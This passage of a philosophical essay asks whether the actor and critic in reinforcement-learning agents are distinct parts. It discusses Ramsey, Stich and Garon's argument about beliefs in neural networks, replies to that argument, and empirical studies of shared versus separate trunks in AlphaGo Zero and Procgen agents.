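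But this result is not enough to answer the argument from sharing. Burnston's parts are places in the brain, such as MT and V4, which don't overlap even though each has several functions. His view applies most naturally to the trunk and the heads, or to h₁ and h₂. The actor and the critic are more like two tasks that both rely on MT. Counting them as distinct requires the further idea that whole mechanisms can overlap. Burnston mentions an account by William Bechtel and Arnon Levy in which they can, and in which mechanisms may also gain and lose parts over time or exist only briefly.

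The motor-cortex case also differs from a shared trunk in a way that supports the sceptic. The monkey's cells served one task at a time, and the difference in context helped to separate the two functions. A shared agent computes its policy and value together, from the same trunk output in a single pass. MT is a closer comparison, because a moving object has a depth at the same time. Burnston reports that the cells' responses to motion and depth are statistically independent, so MT can represent either one without the other. In the two-unit network, the policy and value are not independent across observations, because each determines the other. Other networks may differ, and one would have to measure each to find out.

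Ramsey, Stich and Garon similarly argued that ordinary psychology requires beliefs to be functionally discrete, so that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. Burnston claims only that a system's complexity alone is not enough to infer that decomposition fails. He says explicitly that this does not show that every system can be decomposed, and his argument does not show that beliefs, or actors and critics, are functionally discrete.

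## Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network: many beliefs in one set of weights

The closest precedent for the argument from sharing is about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small neural network to judge sentences about animals. They argued that if human memory works the way this network does, people have no beliefs. Philosophers call the view that beliefs don't exist *eliminativism*.

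The claim is conditional, since Ramsey and colleagues don't say that human memory works this way. They accept that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could reverse the argument and use it against connectionist models, the term researchers then used for neural networks of this kind.

### Propositional modularity

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs and desires as states with three features. They are *functionally discrete*, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same, and one can be at work while another is idle. They are *semantically interpretable*, meaning each is about something and has its typical causes and effects because of what it is about. They are *causally active*, meaning they produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues call this cluster of claims *propositional modularity*.

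Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. Common sense allows that only the second desire moved her to go there today, even though the first would have done so if she had not had the second. Inspector Clouseau suspects a butler who claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief, or from both, that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which he used.

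Older models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, and can say which nodes a particular search activated.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues' first network, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs coded a sentence's subject and the last eight coded its predicate. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connection weights and five biases (constants that the hidden and output units add), for a total of 73 adjustable numbers.

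| Sentence | Subject | Predicate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | True |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

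The training set for Network A had sixteen sentences, ten of them true and six false. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and the researchers could not identify any of these differences as the extra belief.

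### From shared weights to no beliefs

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, breaks the argument into four steps, which in outline are:

1. The network has no discrete part that represents any one proposition.
2. So we can't plausibly say that the representation of a particular proposition plays a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular episodes of thought.
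4. So if the best models of human thought are networks like this one, common-sense psychology is false.

A false theory can still be about real things. Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets but still believed in planets. Chemists, however, concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling these cases apart. They suggest checking whether anything in the new theory could be identified with the thing in the old one, and they find nothing in Network A that could be a belief.

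They also argue that beliefs would not form a scientific kind. People ordinarily group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and generalize about them. Networks A and B both store that information, and a network trained on a few more or fewer sentences would too, but connectionist theory has no way to describe what their weights have in common.

Critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. Each sentence produces its own four activity levels, such as 21, 75, 73 and 12 for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues reply that a person has many beliefs at once and keeps them for years, whereas the network has at most one such pattern at a time. Critics also suggested that a belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend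 on the same weights, so it makes no sense to say that the one for the hotel was active in Clouseau while the one for the train was not.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon concede that the network might contain a discrete code that nobody has noticed, just as a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete it without affecting other sentences. Finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to the critic to give some reason to expect one.

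### Adding and deleting a single belief

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) argue against an assumption they attribute to Ramsey and colleagues, that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in them is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. Egan reports that it is a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

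The codes in the table make it possible to try something similar on Network A. Inputs 9 and 10, the first two digits of the predicate, are 0 in all sixteen original sentences and 1 in "Fish have eggs". An input of 0 contributes nothing to the hidden units, so the weights from these two inputs can change without affecting any of the sixteen answers. For each hidden unit, let wₙ be the weight from input n, and set

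w₉ = w₁₁ + w₁₂ − w₁₃ − w₁₀.

"Fish have eggs" now affects the hidden units exactly as "Fish have scales" does, so the network accepts it. This edit changes four numbers, and changing them back deletes the belief. Network B's weights differed so widely from Network A's because the whole network had been retrained, which adding the new sentence did not require.

But the weights from input 9 only matter for sentences about eggs, so the part that makes the difference is not shared. To refute Ramsey and colleagues, someone would have to find a discrete belief in weights that several beliefs use. It is also unclear what the four weights represent. After the edit, "Dogs have eggs" has the same effect as "Dogs have scales", and the network rejects it. So the four weights make the network treat having eggs like having scales. The belief that fish have eggs depends on both these weights and whatever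 the rest of the network stores about fish and scales.

The original sentences are harder to separate. Digit by digit, their codes satisfy

dogs have fur = cats have fur + dogs have paws − cats have paws.

Each hidden unit receives a weighted sum of the digits plus a constant, so the same equation holds for these totals. Any change to the first layer that leaves the totals the same for three of the sentences also leaves them the same for the fourth. Deleting "Dogs have fur" by editing that layer therefore changes how the hidden units respond to at least one of the other three. The last layer is even more constrained, since it has only five adjustable numbers and fifteen other answers to preserve.

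An edit that slightly changes the outputs for the other sentences could still leave them on the correct side of 0.9 or 0.1, so "Dogs have fur" might be removable in this looser sense. How discrete a belief is in this network therefore depends on how much change to the other outputs we are willing to ignore and on how the training sentences overlap, not just on whether the beliefs share weights.

### Clark's appeal to higher-level patterns

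Andy Clark argued that we can identify the belief that caused an action without finding a separate part of the network for it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich illustrates the proposal with a person who sees a car crash and dials 999. The person would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. On Clark's view, this is enough to make the first belief a cause of the call and the second not, no matter how much their storage overlaps.

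Stich objects that the test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler was lying, and his belief about the hotel never came to mind. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

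The usual way to repair this kind of test is to look at how the effect came about. If two people throw stones at a window and one stone arrives first, that stone broke the glass, even though the other would have broken it a moment later. To apply this to Clouseau, we would have to look at what happened in his head. Ramsey and colleagues say that if he is like Network A, we will find no difference there between the two beliefs. Clark's test also requires a definite idea of what the agent would be like without the belief. We can remove "Fish have eggs" by restoring four weights, but there are many ways to remove "Dogs have fur". Each disturbs different neighbours, so they may give different answers about what the agent would then have done.

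Clark later took a more radical position in *Associative Engines*. According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark held that having a concept means having a collection of skills, which need have nothing in common except that they matter to people using ordinary psychology. Clark also denied that ordinary psychology must treat beliefs and desires as straightforward causes. On this view, discoveries about weights can't show that there are no beliefs, but the view risks counting too many things as believers, such as a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table, or a body that Martians steer from a distance. Clark excludes them by requiring that a believer be conscious and able to judge that it has misapplied a concept. Stich replies that his cat almost certainly can't make that judgement, but that his family would insist that it has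 beliefs.

Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that beliefs, as commonly understood, are less discrete than Ramsey and colleagues claim. A belief explains an action only against a large background of skills, desires and other beliefs. If that background changed enough, the belief's content and effects would change too. The common understanding therefore requires only moderate discreteness, which Corbí thinks a network of partly separate modules could provide. The point about background seems right for Henry, whose belief about the keys depends on his knowing what a refrigerator is. It doesn't help much with Clouseau, because his background can be the same whether he uses the belief about the train or the one about the hotel.

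### What common sense says about architecture

Egan accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, but she rejects the move from step 1 to step 2 because a representation spread across a network can still have effects. She adds that a state can be discrete in one science but not in the science below it. For example, geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a single thing with a distinct effect, and they can be right even if its molecules have no special significance in biochemistry.

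The sickle-cell mutation is an awkward example because its effect is very local. It changes one amino acid in a chain of haemoglobin. But the general point does not depend on this example. An economist can say that a rise in interest rates caused house prices to fall without finding the rise in any one place.

Egan holds that common-sense psychology is committed to internal states with certain causes and effects, but not to any view of how a brain or computer realizes them. Part of her evidence is that children have the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven, while nothing suggests that they have views about cognitive architecture. Common-sense psychology could still be false, for instance if most people were remote-controlled robots, but finding that memory is distributed would not show this.

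Bogdan reaches a similar conclusion in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* by distinguishing two readings of propositional modularity. The first is only that some mechanism implements discrete beliefs, much as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. Common sense may well be committed to that, but no discovery about networks would refute it. The second is that the mechanism itself is divided the way our descriptions of beliefs are. A network could refute that, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common sense claims it. We say both that someone sees a boat and that she sees that the boat is approaching, without supposing that she has a different visual system for each.

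Stich later retreated from the original conclusion without accepting these replies. In his review of Clark's book, he says that philosophers on all sides, including himself, have made claims about what ordinary people think without doing the experiments needed to find out. In the earlier paper, he argues that even if common-sense psychology is seriously wrong, it may not follow that there are no beliefs. On one theory of reference, "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what common-sense psychology says, so it would refer to nothing, while on another it refers to whatever the word was originally attached to, and we may simply have been wrong about that thing. Stich thinks that our intuitions about reference don't provide an answer in such cases, so "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. Similarly, on one reading of the argument from sharing, there is no fact about the realizer,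 although Stich's indeterminacy comes from the meaning of a word.

### From beliefs to actor and critic

Both arguments infer from shared weights that two states are not distinct, so Egan's objection to step 2 applies to both. But an actor and a critic differ in more ways than two beliefs in Network A do. Network A used the same output unit for all sixteen sentences and was trained on the same kind of error for each. The CartPole agent has separate policy and value heads, each with its own error. It is also clear what it means for the value head to be idle while the policy head works, since this happens whenever an A2C agent chooses an action.

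The arguments also differ in what they try to distinguish. Ramsey and colleagues ask whether one belief is distinct from another, while the argument from sharing is about whether the part that chooses is distinct from the part that evaluates. The parts could be distinct even if the beliefs were not, just as a library could have a separate catalogue and lending desk even if nobody could remove one catalogue entry without disturbing its neighbours.

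How much Egan's and Bogdan's replies help depends on the theory of desire. On the action-based theory, how the agent stores its dispositions to act hardly matters. But the reward theory leaves the underlying nature of desire for science to discover, so someone who holds it can't say that the agent's internal organization is irrelevant.

The original argument is a bigger problem for particular desires than for components. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for juice and 4 for warmth, and its critic estimates the total. Assume for simplicity that the agent's desires are located in the critic's estimates of these rewards. Juice and warmth then share one output and one training error, just as two sentences in Network A do.

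Let j be 1 if a room contains juice and 0 if not, and let k be the same for warmth. An accurate critic computes

value = 10j + 4k.

Its trunk might have one unit for j and another for k, and an experimenter could then remove either. Or it might have units f₁ = j + k and f₂ = j − k, and compute 7f₁ + 3f₂, which gives the same values. Neither unit represents juice alone, but raising both by the same amount has the same effect as adding juice without changing warmth. The two desires are then discrete as directions in the trunk, though not as units.

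This depends on what the agent has experienced. If juice and warmth always come together, the critic needs only one feature, worth 14 points, and nothing in its weights determines how many of those points are for juice. Even if the agent's critic were clearly distinct from its actor, there would be no fact about whether the agent valued juice more than warmth. "Dogs have fur" was hard to remove for a related reason, since its code was a combination of three other codes.

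Even when the two directions are separate, the agent may not be able to act on one desire while the other stays idle, as common sense allows Alice to do. If a room contains both juice and warmth, this critic adds 10 and 4 every time, so both desires affect its evaluation. A different design could let one desire stay idle, for example by first selecting a goal and then evaluating rooms only by that goal. An engineer could give the critic two value heads, one trained on juice and the other on warmth, and add their outputs. Each desire would then have its own head and training error, and the two would be related as actor and critic are in an ordinary shared agent.

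## Go and Procgen: the same agents with shared and with separate trunks

Copying a trained trunk, as in the CartPole example, leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but two trunks that train separately from the start can encode different things. Researchers who compared shared and separate trunks found that sharing made a Go program much stronger but mostly made agents worse at Procgen, a set of video games.

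### One network or two in Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had two neural networks. The policy network gave a probability for each move. DeepMind trained it to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a position. DeepMind trained it on games that the policy network played against itself. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations. The policy network narrowed the search to promising moves, and the value network helped judge the positions they led to. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had the same two-network design.

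Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with one. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Going by the layer sizes they give, the trunk of the smaller version has about 22.5 million weights, and the policy and value heads together have about 0.36 million, or 1.6 percent of the total. Training lowers a single loss:

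loss = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

Here z is 1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost, and v is the value head's estimate of z. **p** contains the policy head's move probabilities, and **π** contains the search's, which usually select stronger moves. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the player won, v was 0.4, and the search put all its probability on one move, to which the policy head had given 0.5. The critic's part of the loss is then 0.36 and the actor's is 0.69, and both contribute to the updates to the trunk's weights.

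AlphaGo Zero differed from its predecessors in several ways, so Silver and colleagues tested the network's design separately. They built four networks. Two had a single trunk with both heads, and two had one trunk for the policy and another for the value. In each pair, one network used ordinary convolutional layers, as in the version that beat Lee Sedol, and the other used residual layers, which add a block's input to its output. All four learned from the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. The researchers then combined each network with the same search program and gave it five seconds per move.

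Combining the policy and value networks into one raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, on top of a gain of more than 600 from residual layers. A player 600 points ahead should win about 97 percent of games. The joint network also predicted the winners of games between human professionals more accurately, though it was slightly worse at predicting their moves.

Part of the 600-point gain comes from faster search. A program with two trunks has to run both to get a policy and a value for the same position, so it can examine fewer positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues accept this, but they think it matters more that training on both tasks pushes the network towards a common representation with several uses. Games with a fixed number of positions per move, instead of a fixed time, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

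The slight loss in move prediction is also hard to interpret, because predicting human moves is not the same as playing well. In another experiment, the self-taught network predicted only 49.0 percent of professional moves, compared with 54.3 percent for a network trained on human games, but the self-taught program was a much stronger player.

Some evidence suggests that sharing also helps a critic avoid memorizing its training games. An earlier network trained on human games had a value error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones, while the joint network had errors of 0.177 and 0.185. The comparison was not controlled, because the joint network also had a newer architecture and its training gave the value error a hundredth of its usual weight.

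All four networks have a distinct actor and critic by the output-use criterion, because the search uses move probabilities to choose which moves to explore and values to evaluate the resulting positions. They also do by the training-function criterion, because each head has its own term in the loss. The joint networks differ from the separate ones only by the separate-parts criterion. The improvement in value prediction suggests that the critic in the joint networks used features shaped partly by the actor's error, so assigning the trunk to either one alone would be arbitrary.

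### PPO and the problem of unfamiliar levels

Procgen is a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. In the usual test, researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, then measure its score on levels it has not seen.

The standard agent for these experiments uses Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far the policy can usefully move in one round of training. Nafi, Ali and Hsu, in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write the objective for a shared network as

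J(θ) = J_π(θ) − α_v L_V(θ) + α_s S_π(θ).

Training raises J. The term L_V is the critic's squared error, and S_π is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread and so encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. The constants α_v and α_s set how much these two terms count. J_π is the actor's objective, the average over many time steps of

min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

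where Â is the estimated advantage of the action the agent took, and r is the new probability of that action divided by the old one. Suppose the person in the kitchen had a 0.5 chance of grinding beans, with an advantage of +3. If an update raises the chance to 0.65, r is 1.3 and r Â is 3.9. With ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces 1.3 with 1.2, which gives 3.6, and the formula takes the smaller number. Raising the probability above 0.6 therefore brings no further benefit in that round.

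All three terms depend on θ, which includes the trunk.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the joint objective can make an agent overfit to peculiarities of its training levels. Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the agent's right and reaching it earns 10 points. Two levels begin with the agent, bombs and platform in equivalent positions, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The agent should move right in both. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, the opening position is worth about 9.76 points in the black level and 9.51 in the blue.

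The critic can predict these values only by telling the levels apart, and the background colour makes that easy. But the colour doesn't affect how long a level is, and the actor doesn't need it to choose actions. In a shared agent, training on the critic's error pushes the trunk to encode the colour, and the policy may come to depend on it. The agent may then act badly on a new level with an unfamiliar background, even though the right move hasn't changed.

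This problem doesn't arise in Go. The board is always the same size, the program sees all of it, and the features useful for judging who is winning are plausibly much the same as those useful for choosing a move. That may be why sharing a trunk had such different effects in Go and Procgen, although the experiments also differed in their algorithms and in how the agents used their critics.

### Partial and complete separation

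Raileanu and Fergus say that training two networks is not enough to solve the problem. They cite an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues in which agents with separate networks learned much less than agents with a shared one, and made no visible progress on many Procgen games. They attribute this to the actor's objective, whose sparse and noisy corrections are a poor basis for learning to interpret images. The critic's error gives denser corrections, so an actor trained without it may never learn useful features.

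Cobbe and colleagues' own solution, published in 2021, was Phasic Policy Gradient, or PPG. It trains an agent in alternating phases. During the policy phases, it trains actor and critic much as PPO does. After a number of these it runs an auxiliary phase, in which it teaches the actor's trunk to predict value from all the data the agent has collected since the last one. As Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the decoupled version adds a temporary value head to the actor's trunk and minimizes

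(V_aux − V_target)² + β D_KL(old policy ‖ new policy).

D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. In the shared version, a stop-gradient blocks the critic's error from the trunk during the policy phases, so the error reaches the trunk only during the auxiliary phase.

The second term of this loss addresses the side effect seen in the two-unit network, where one step on the critic's error raised P(act) from 0.881 to 0.917. With β = 1, that change would add a penalty of only 0.008, while a fall from 0.881 to 0.5 would add 0.33. PPG therefore allows small changes to the policy and discourages large ones. In effect, its training routinely favors changes to the trunk that improve the value estimate and leave the policy nearly unchanged, which are the changes an experimenter would look for when testing for separate modifiability.

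Raileanu and Fergus instead gave the actor a different source of dense corrections. Their first algorithm, DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), has a separate value network, and a policy network with one head for the policy and one that predicts the advantage of the action taken. The policy network's objective is

J_π + α_s S_π − α_a (A_predicted − Â)².

In the Ninja example, the value of the opening position depends on the level's length, but the advantage of moving right over the agent's other actions doesn't have to. Encoding the background therefore helps the trunk less in predicting the advantage than in predicting the value.

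Raileanu and Fergus's second algorithm, IDAAC, adds a discriminator, a network that receives the actor trunk's outputs for two observations from the same episode and estimates which observation came first. The discriminator learns to get the order right, and the actor's trunk learns to produce outputs on which the discriminator can do no better than chance. If the trunk succeeds, its outputs contain little information about how many steps remain in the level. At publication, IDAAC had the best results to date on unseen Procgen levels.

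DAAC's policy and value networks share no weights, but the policy network also contains a second evaluator, the advantage head. Someone who locates an agent's desires in its evaluations must therefore consider both the value network and the advantage head. These are not independent, because the advantage head's targets come from the value network's estimates. The agent uses neither when it picks an action. By the separate-parts criterion, the policy and value networks are distinct, but the advantage head has the same status as any critic on a shared trunk.

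Sharing can also be partial. Nafi and colleagues compared four places to split a network of 15 convolutional layers, arranged in three blocks of five.

| Design | Layers that both heads use | Total layers | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

Performance did not improve steadily down the table, as it should have if sharing simply did harm. Across the 16 Procgen games, late separation had the highest interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean than late separation, and early separation did worse than late. Late separation also did best in Crafter, another game with varied environments.

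Nafi and colleagues suggest that the actor and critic both need the edges, dots and object parts that early layers detect, and that only the later layers need to differ. They think early separation deprives the actor of useful corrections from the critic. Their fully separate agent avoids this because it follows the design of Raileanu and Fergus, which has an advantage head and trains the two networks in separate phases. It is therefore less useful as a test of weight sharing alone, since it differs from the other three agents in more than where the network divides.

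One game, Plunder, required full separation. A countdown timer at the top of the screen gives a direct clue to how much reward the agent can still earn. The researchers mapped which parts of the image most affected each output. In the late-separated agent, the policy responded to the whole timer bar, apparently because the critic influenced the shared layers. The fully separate policy responded mainly to the bar's end mark.

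The separate-parts criterion does not fit these four designs well. It groups the late-separated agent with the fully shared one, even though the late-separated actor and critic each have five convolutional layers of their own and can respond to different objects.

### Four measures of what a trunk encodes

Most of this work compared scores. Garcin and colleagues asked directly whether separate actors and critics encode different things. They measured mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another:

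I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of an agent's observations come from a level with a black background and half from a level with a blue one. If the trunk's output reveals the colour, it carries one bit of information about the level. If the output is statistically independent of the level, it carries none.

With Z for the trunk's output at one time step and Z′ for its output at the next, the four measures are:

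- I(Z; L), how much Z reveals about which training level the agent is in.
- I(Z; V), how much Z reveals about the reward still to come.
- I((Z, Z′); A), how much two successive outputs reveal about the action the agent took between them.
- I(Z; Z′), how easily one can tell a pair of outputs from successive steps from a pair that are not successive.

Information about the level matters because it limits how badly an agent can generalize. Garcin and colleagues show that the gap between an agent's expected score on training levels and on all levels is at most

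√( (2D² / number of training levels) × I(Z_A; L) ),

where Z_A is the output of the actor's trunk and D is twice the largest possible size of a state's value. In Ninja, values can't exceed 10, so D is 20, and with 200 levels the bound is 2√I. If the actor's trunk identified every level exactly, I would be about 5.3 in natural units, and the gap could be as large as 4.6 points. If the trunk revealed nothing about the level, there would be no gap. The formula gives only a maximum, so an agent with a high I may still generalize well.

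### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary inspection job to explain why an actor and a critic should encode different things. The agent accepts or rejects each part that comes down an assembly line. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part being judged. The agent gets more reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of parts.

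Suppose a level has a good part, a defective part and another good part, in that order, and each correct decision earns 1 point. An actor needs only two trunk outputs, one for "accept" and one for "reject". A critic that predicts the points still to be earned by correct decisions needs trunk outputs that encode how many parts are left, because the values of the three states are 3, 2 and 1.

| Part | Correct action | Value |
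|---|---|---|
| First (good) | Accept | 3 |
| Second (defective) | Reject | 2 |
| Third (good) | Accept | 1 |

The actor's two outputs reveal the action perfectly but, if defects occur at random, contain no information about the next part. They may reveal a little about the level, because some levels have more defective parts than others. The critic's outputs reveal more about the level, because levels have different numbers of parts, and each output is closely related to the next, since "two left" follows "three left". But they don't show whether the current part is defective, so according to Garcin and colleagues' analysis, an actor that had only these outputs could do no better than reject every part to keep the episode going.

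From this they conclude that one trunk generally cannot be optimal, or nearly optimal, for both tasks. The claim depends on their definition of optimal. A trunk is optimal for a task if a head reading its output can achieve the lowest possible loss and no other trunk that allows this has fewer distinct outputs. A shared trunk for the three-part level could encode both the correct action and the number of parts left, which would require up to six outputs, given two actions and three possible counts. Both heads could then perform perfectly, but the trunk would not be optimal for either, because the actor needs only two outputs and the critic only three.

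So the example does not show that a shared trunk must worsen an agent's performance. The extra outputs do harm if the trunk is too small to hold everything, or if they encourage the actor to rely on irrelevant details, as in Ninja. Garcin and colleagues offer the general claim as a hypothesis and don't prove it for every environment, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, if every level had one part, and a correct acceptance earned 2 points and a correct rejection 1, the value would determine the action, and the same two outputs would be optimal for both heads.

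### Results for separate trunks

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen with shared and with separate trunks, then estimated the four quantities from 4,096 time steps collected after training. The table gives the change in each quantity relative to a shared trunk.

| Information in the trunk's output | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the level | −20% | +35% |
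| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Link between successive states | −96% | +324% |

Apart from the actor's gain in value information, this is what we would expect from the assembly line. The actor's trunk encoded more about actions, less about the level, and almost nothing that linked one state to the next. The critic's trunk did the opposite. These changes are relative, so the 324 percent rise could be from a small starting amount.

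Nobody trained the critic to predict the next state, but its trunk came to contain much more information about how states follow one another, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states after it. The trunk still falls short of a world model in the usual sense, since it lost nearly half its information about which action connected two states. An agent would need that information to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

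Separate trunks also led to better scores, and the extra weights don't explain the improvement, because a decoupled agent outperformed a shared agent that had four times as many. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which separate networks barely learned. The experiments differed in how much training each part received, which may matter. Garcin and colleagues made one pass over each batch of Procgen data to train the decoupled agent's actor and nine to train its critic, whereas they made three passes to train the shared agent's actor and critic together.

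The same difference complicates the information measures. A critic that makes nine passes over its data has more opportunity to memorize levels than one that makes three, and an actor that makes only one pass has less. Some of the changes in level information may therefore come from the training schedule rather than the separation. Extra passes would less obviously reduce the critic's information about actions, so the schedule is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

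Garcin and colleagues found broadly similar specialization with PPG and with DCPG, a close variant that trains its critic on delayed targets. Separating the trunks lowered the share of the available information about the level that the actor encoded from 65 to 52 percent with PPO, but raised it from 70 to 76 percent with PPG and hardly changed it with DCPG. PPG and DCPG continue to train the actor's trunk to predict value even when the critic has its own trunk, and Garcin and colleagues attribute most of PPG's increase to those extra updates. Training an actor to predict value can therefore lead it to encode some of the same information as a critic, even when the two share no weights.

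This supports the training-function criterion. Different features help reduce each of the two errors, and the trunks diverge when each error trains a separate trunk. A shared agent is also trained on both errors, so its actor and critic have the same two training functions as those of a decoupled agent.

Finding different information in separate actor and critic trunks does not show that a shared trunk holds that information in separable form. A sceptic can therefore object that the experiment is evidence only about decoupled agents. The objection is right about the trunk's content but less convincing about functions, because the actor and critic do different jobs even when they share a trunk.

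### Value information in a separate actor

The 37 percent increase in the actor's value information is surprising because a decoupled PPO agent never trains its actor to predict value. Its actor and critic have separate optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights. During training, the critic affects the actor only through the advantage, which depends on the critic's estimates.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The advantage might teach the actor's trunk to extract value information more effectively, or the critic might influence the policy so that the agent visits states where the observations contain more of it. To decide between them, they divided the value information in the trunk's output by the value information in the observations. The ratio was 89.3 percent for the shared agent and 90.1 percent for the decoupled one, a difference well within the margin of error.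 The actor's trunk encoded more about value because the observations contained more value information, not because it extracted a larger share.

Changes to the critic's objective had similar effects. Garcin and colleagues added MICo, which arranges a trunk's outputs so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. They applied it only to the critic, but in most cases the agent's observations then contained more information about value and about the next observation. When they trained the critic to predict the environment's dynamics instead, successive observations contained more information about the agent's actions. The amount of information about the level hardly changed, which makes sense because the agent doesn't choose which level it plays.

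This bias usually made the agents perform worse, with one exception. On Procgen, adding MICo to the critic alone hurt the PPO agent, and training the actor to predict the advantage made little difference by itself. Doing both improved the agent's scores sharply and reduced the value information in the observations. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor's extra objective may have cancelled the bias from the critic.

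It does not follow that an actor is always better off without value information. PPG deliberately puts it into the actor's trunk and performs well. Garcin and colleagues reconcile these results by separating information that holds across levels from information that is specific to a level:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)].

The first term on the right is the information the trunk carries about value once the level is known. The part in brackets is the information it carries about value by identifying the level. In Ninja, being close to the goal means a high value in any level, but a black background means a high value only because of which levels were in the training set. PPG's auxiliary phase used data from 32 policy phases at once, and this variety seems to favour information that carries over to new levels. In Garcin and colleagues' tests, PPG's scores improved only when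 the value training used large, varied batches.

The actor and the critic are therefore trained for different functions, but no kind of information is exclusive to either. The actor can encode a good deal about value, and some of that may help it choose actions. Finding value information in a network is thus not enough to identify a critic, and finding it in the actor does not show that the actor and critic are the same component.

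The results also cast doubt on the idea that actor and critic are weakly coupled when only a single number per time step passes between them. That number affects which actions become more likely, the actions affect which states the agent visits, and both networks train on data from those states. Over many updates, a change to the critic can therefore alter what the actor's trunk encodes, even though no gradient passes between the networks.

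In Procgen, the agents generated their own data, so the critic could still influence the actor through the game even when they had separate weights. The fixed set of Go games prevented this, because none of the four networks could affect which positions it learned from.

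## MuZero and Dreamer: two ways of building in a world model

AlphaGo Zero's code used the rules of Go to compute the position after each move in its search, so its network only had to evaluate that position. MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict the results of actions, so each adds a world model to the actor and critic. MuZero trains its world model on the same errors as the actor and critic, while Dreamer trains its world model mainly to reconstruct the agent's observations.

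### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero from three connected networks:

s⁰ = h(observations so far),
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ),
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

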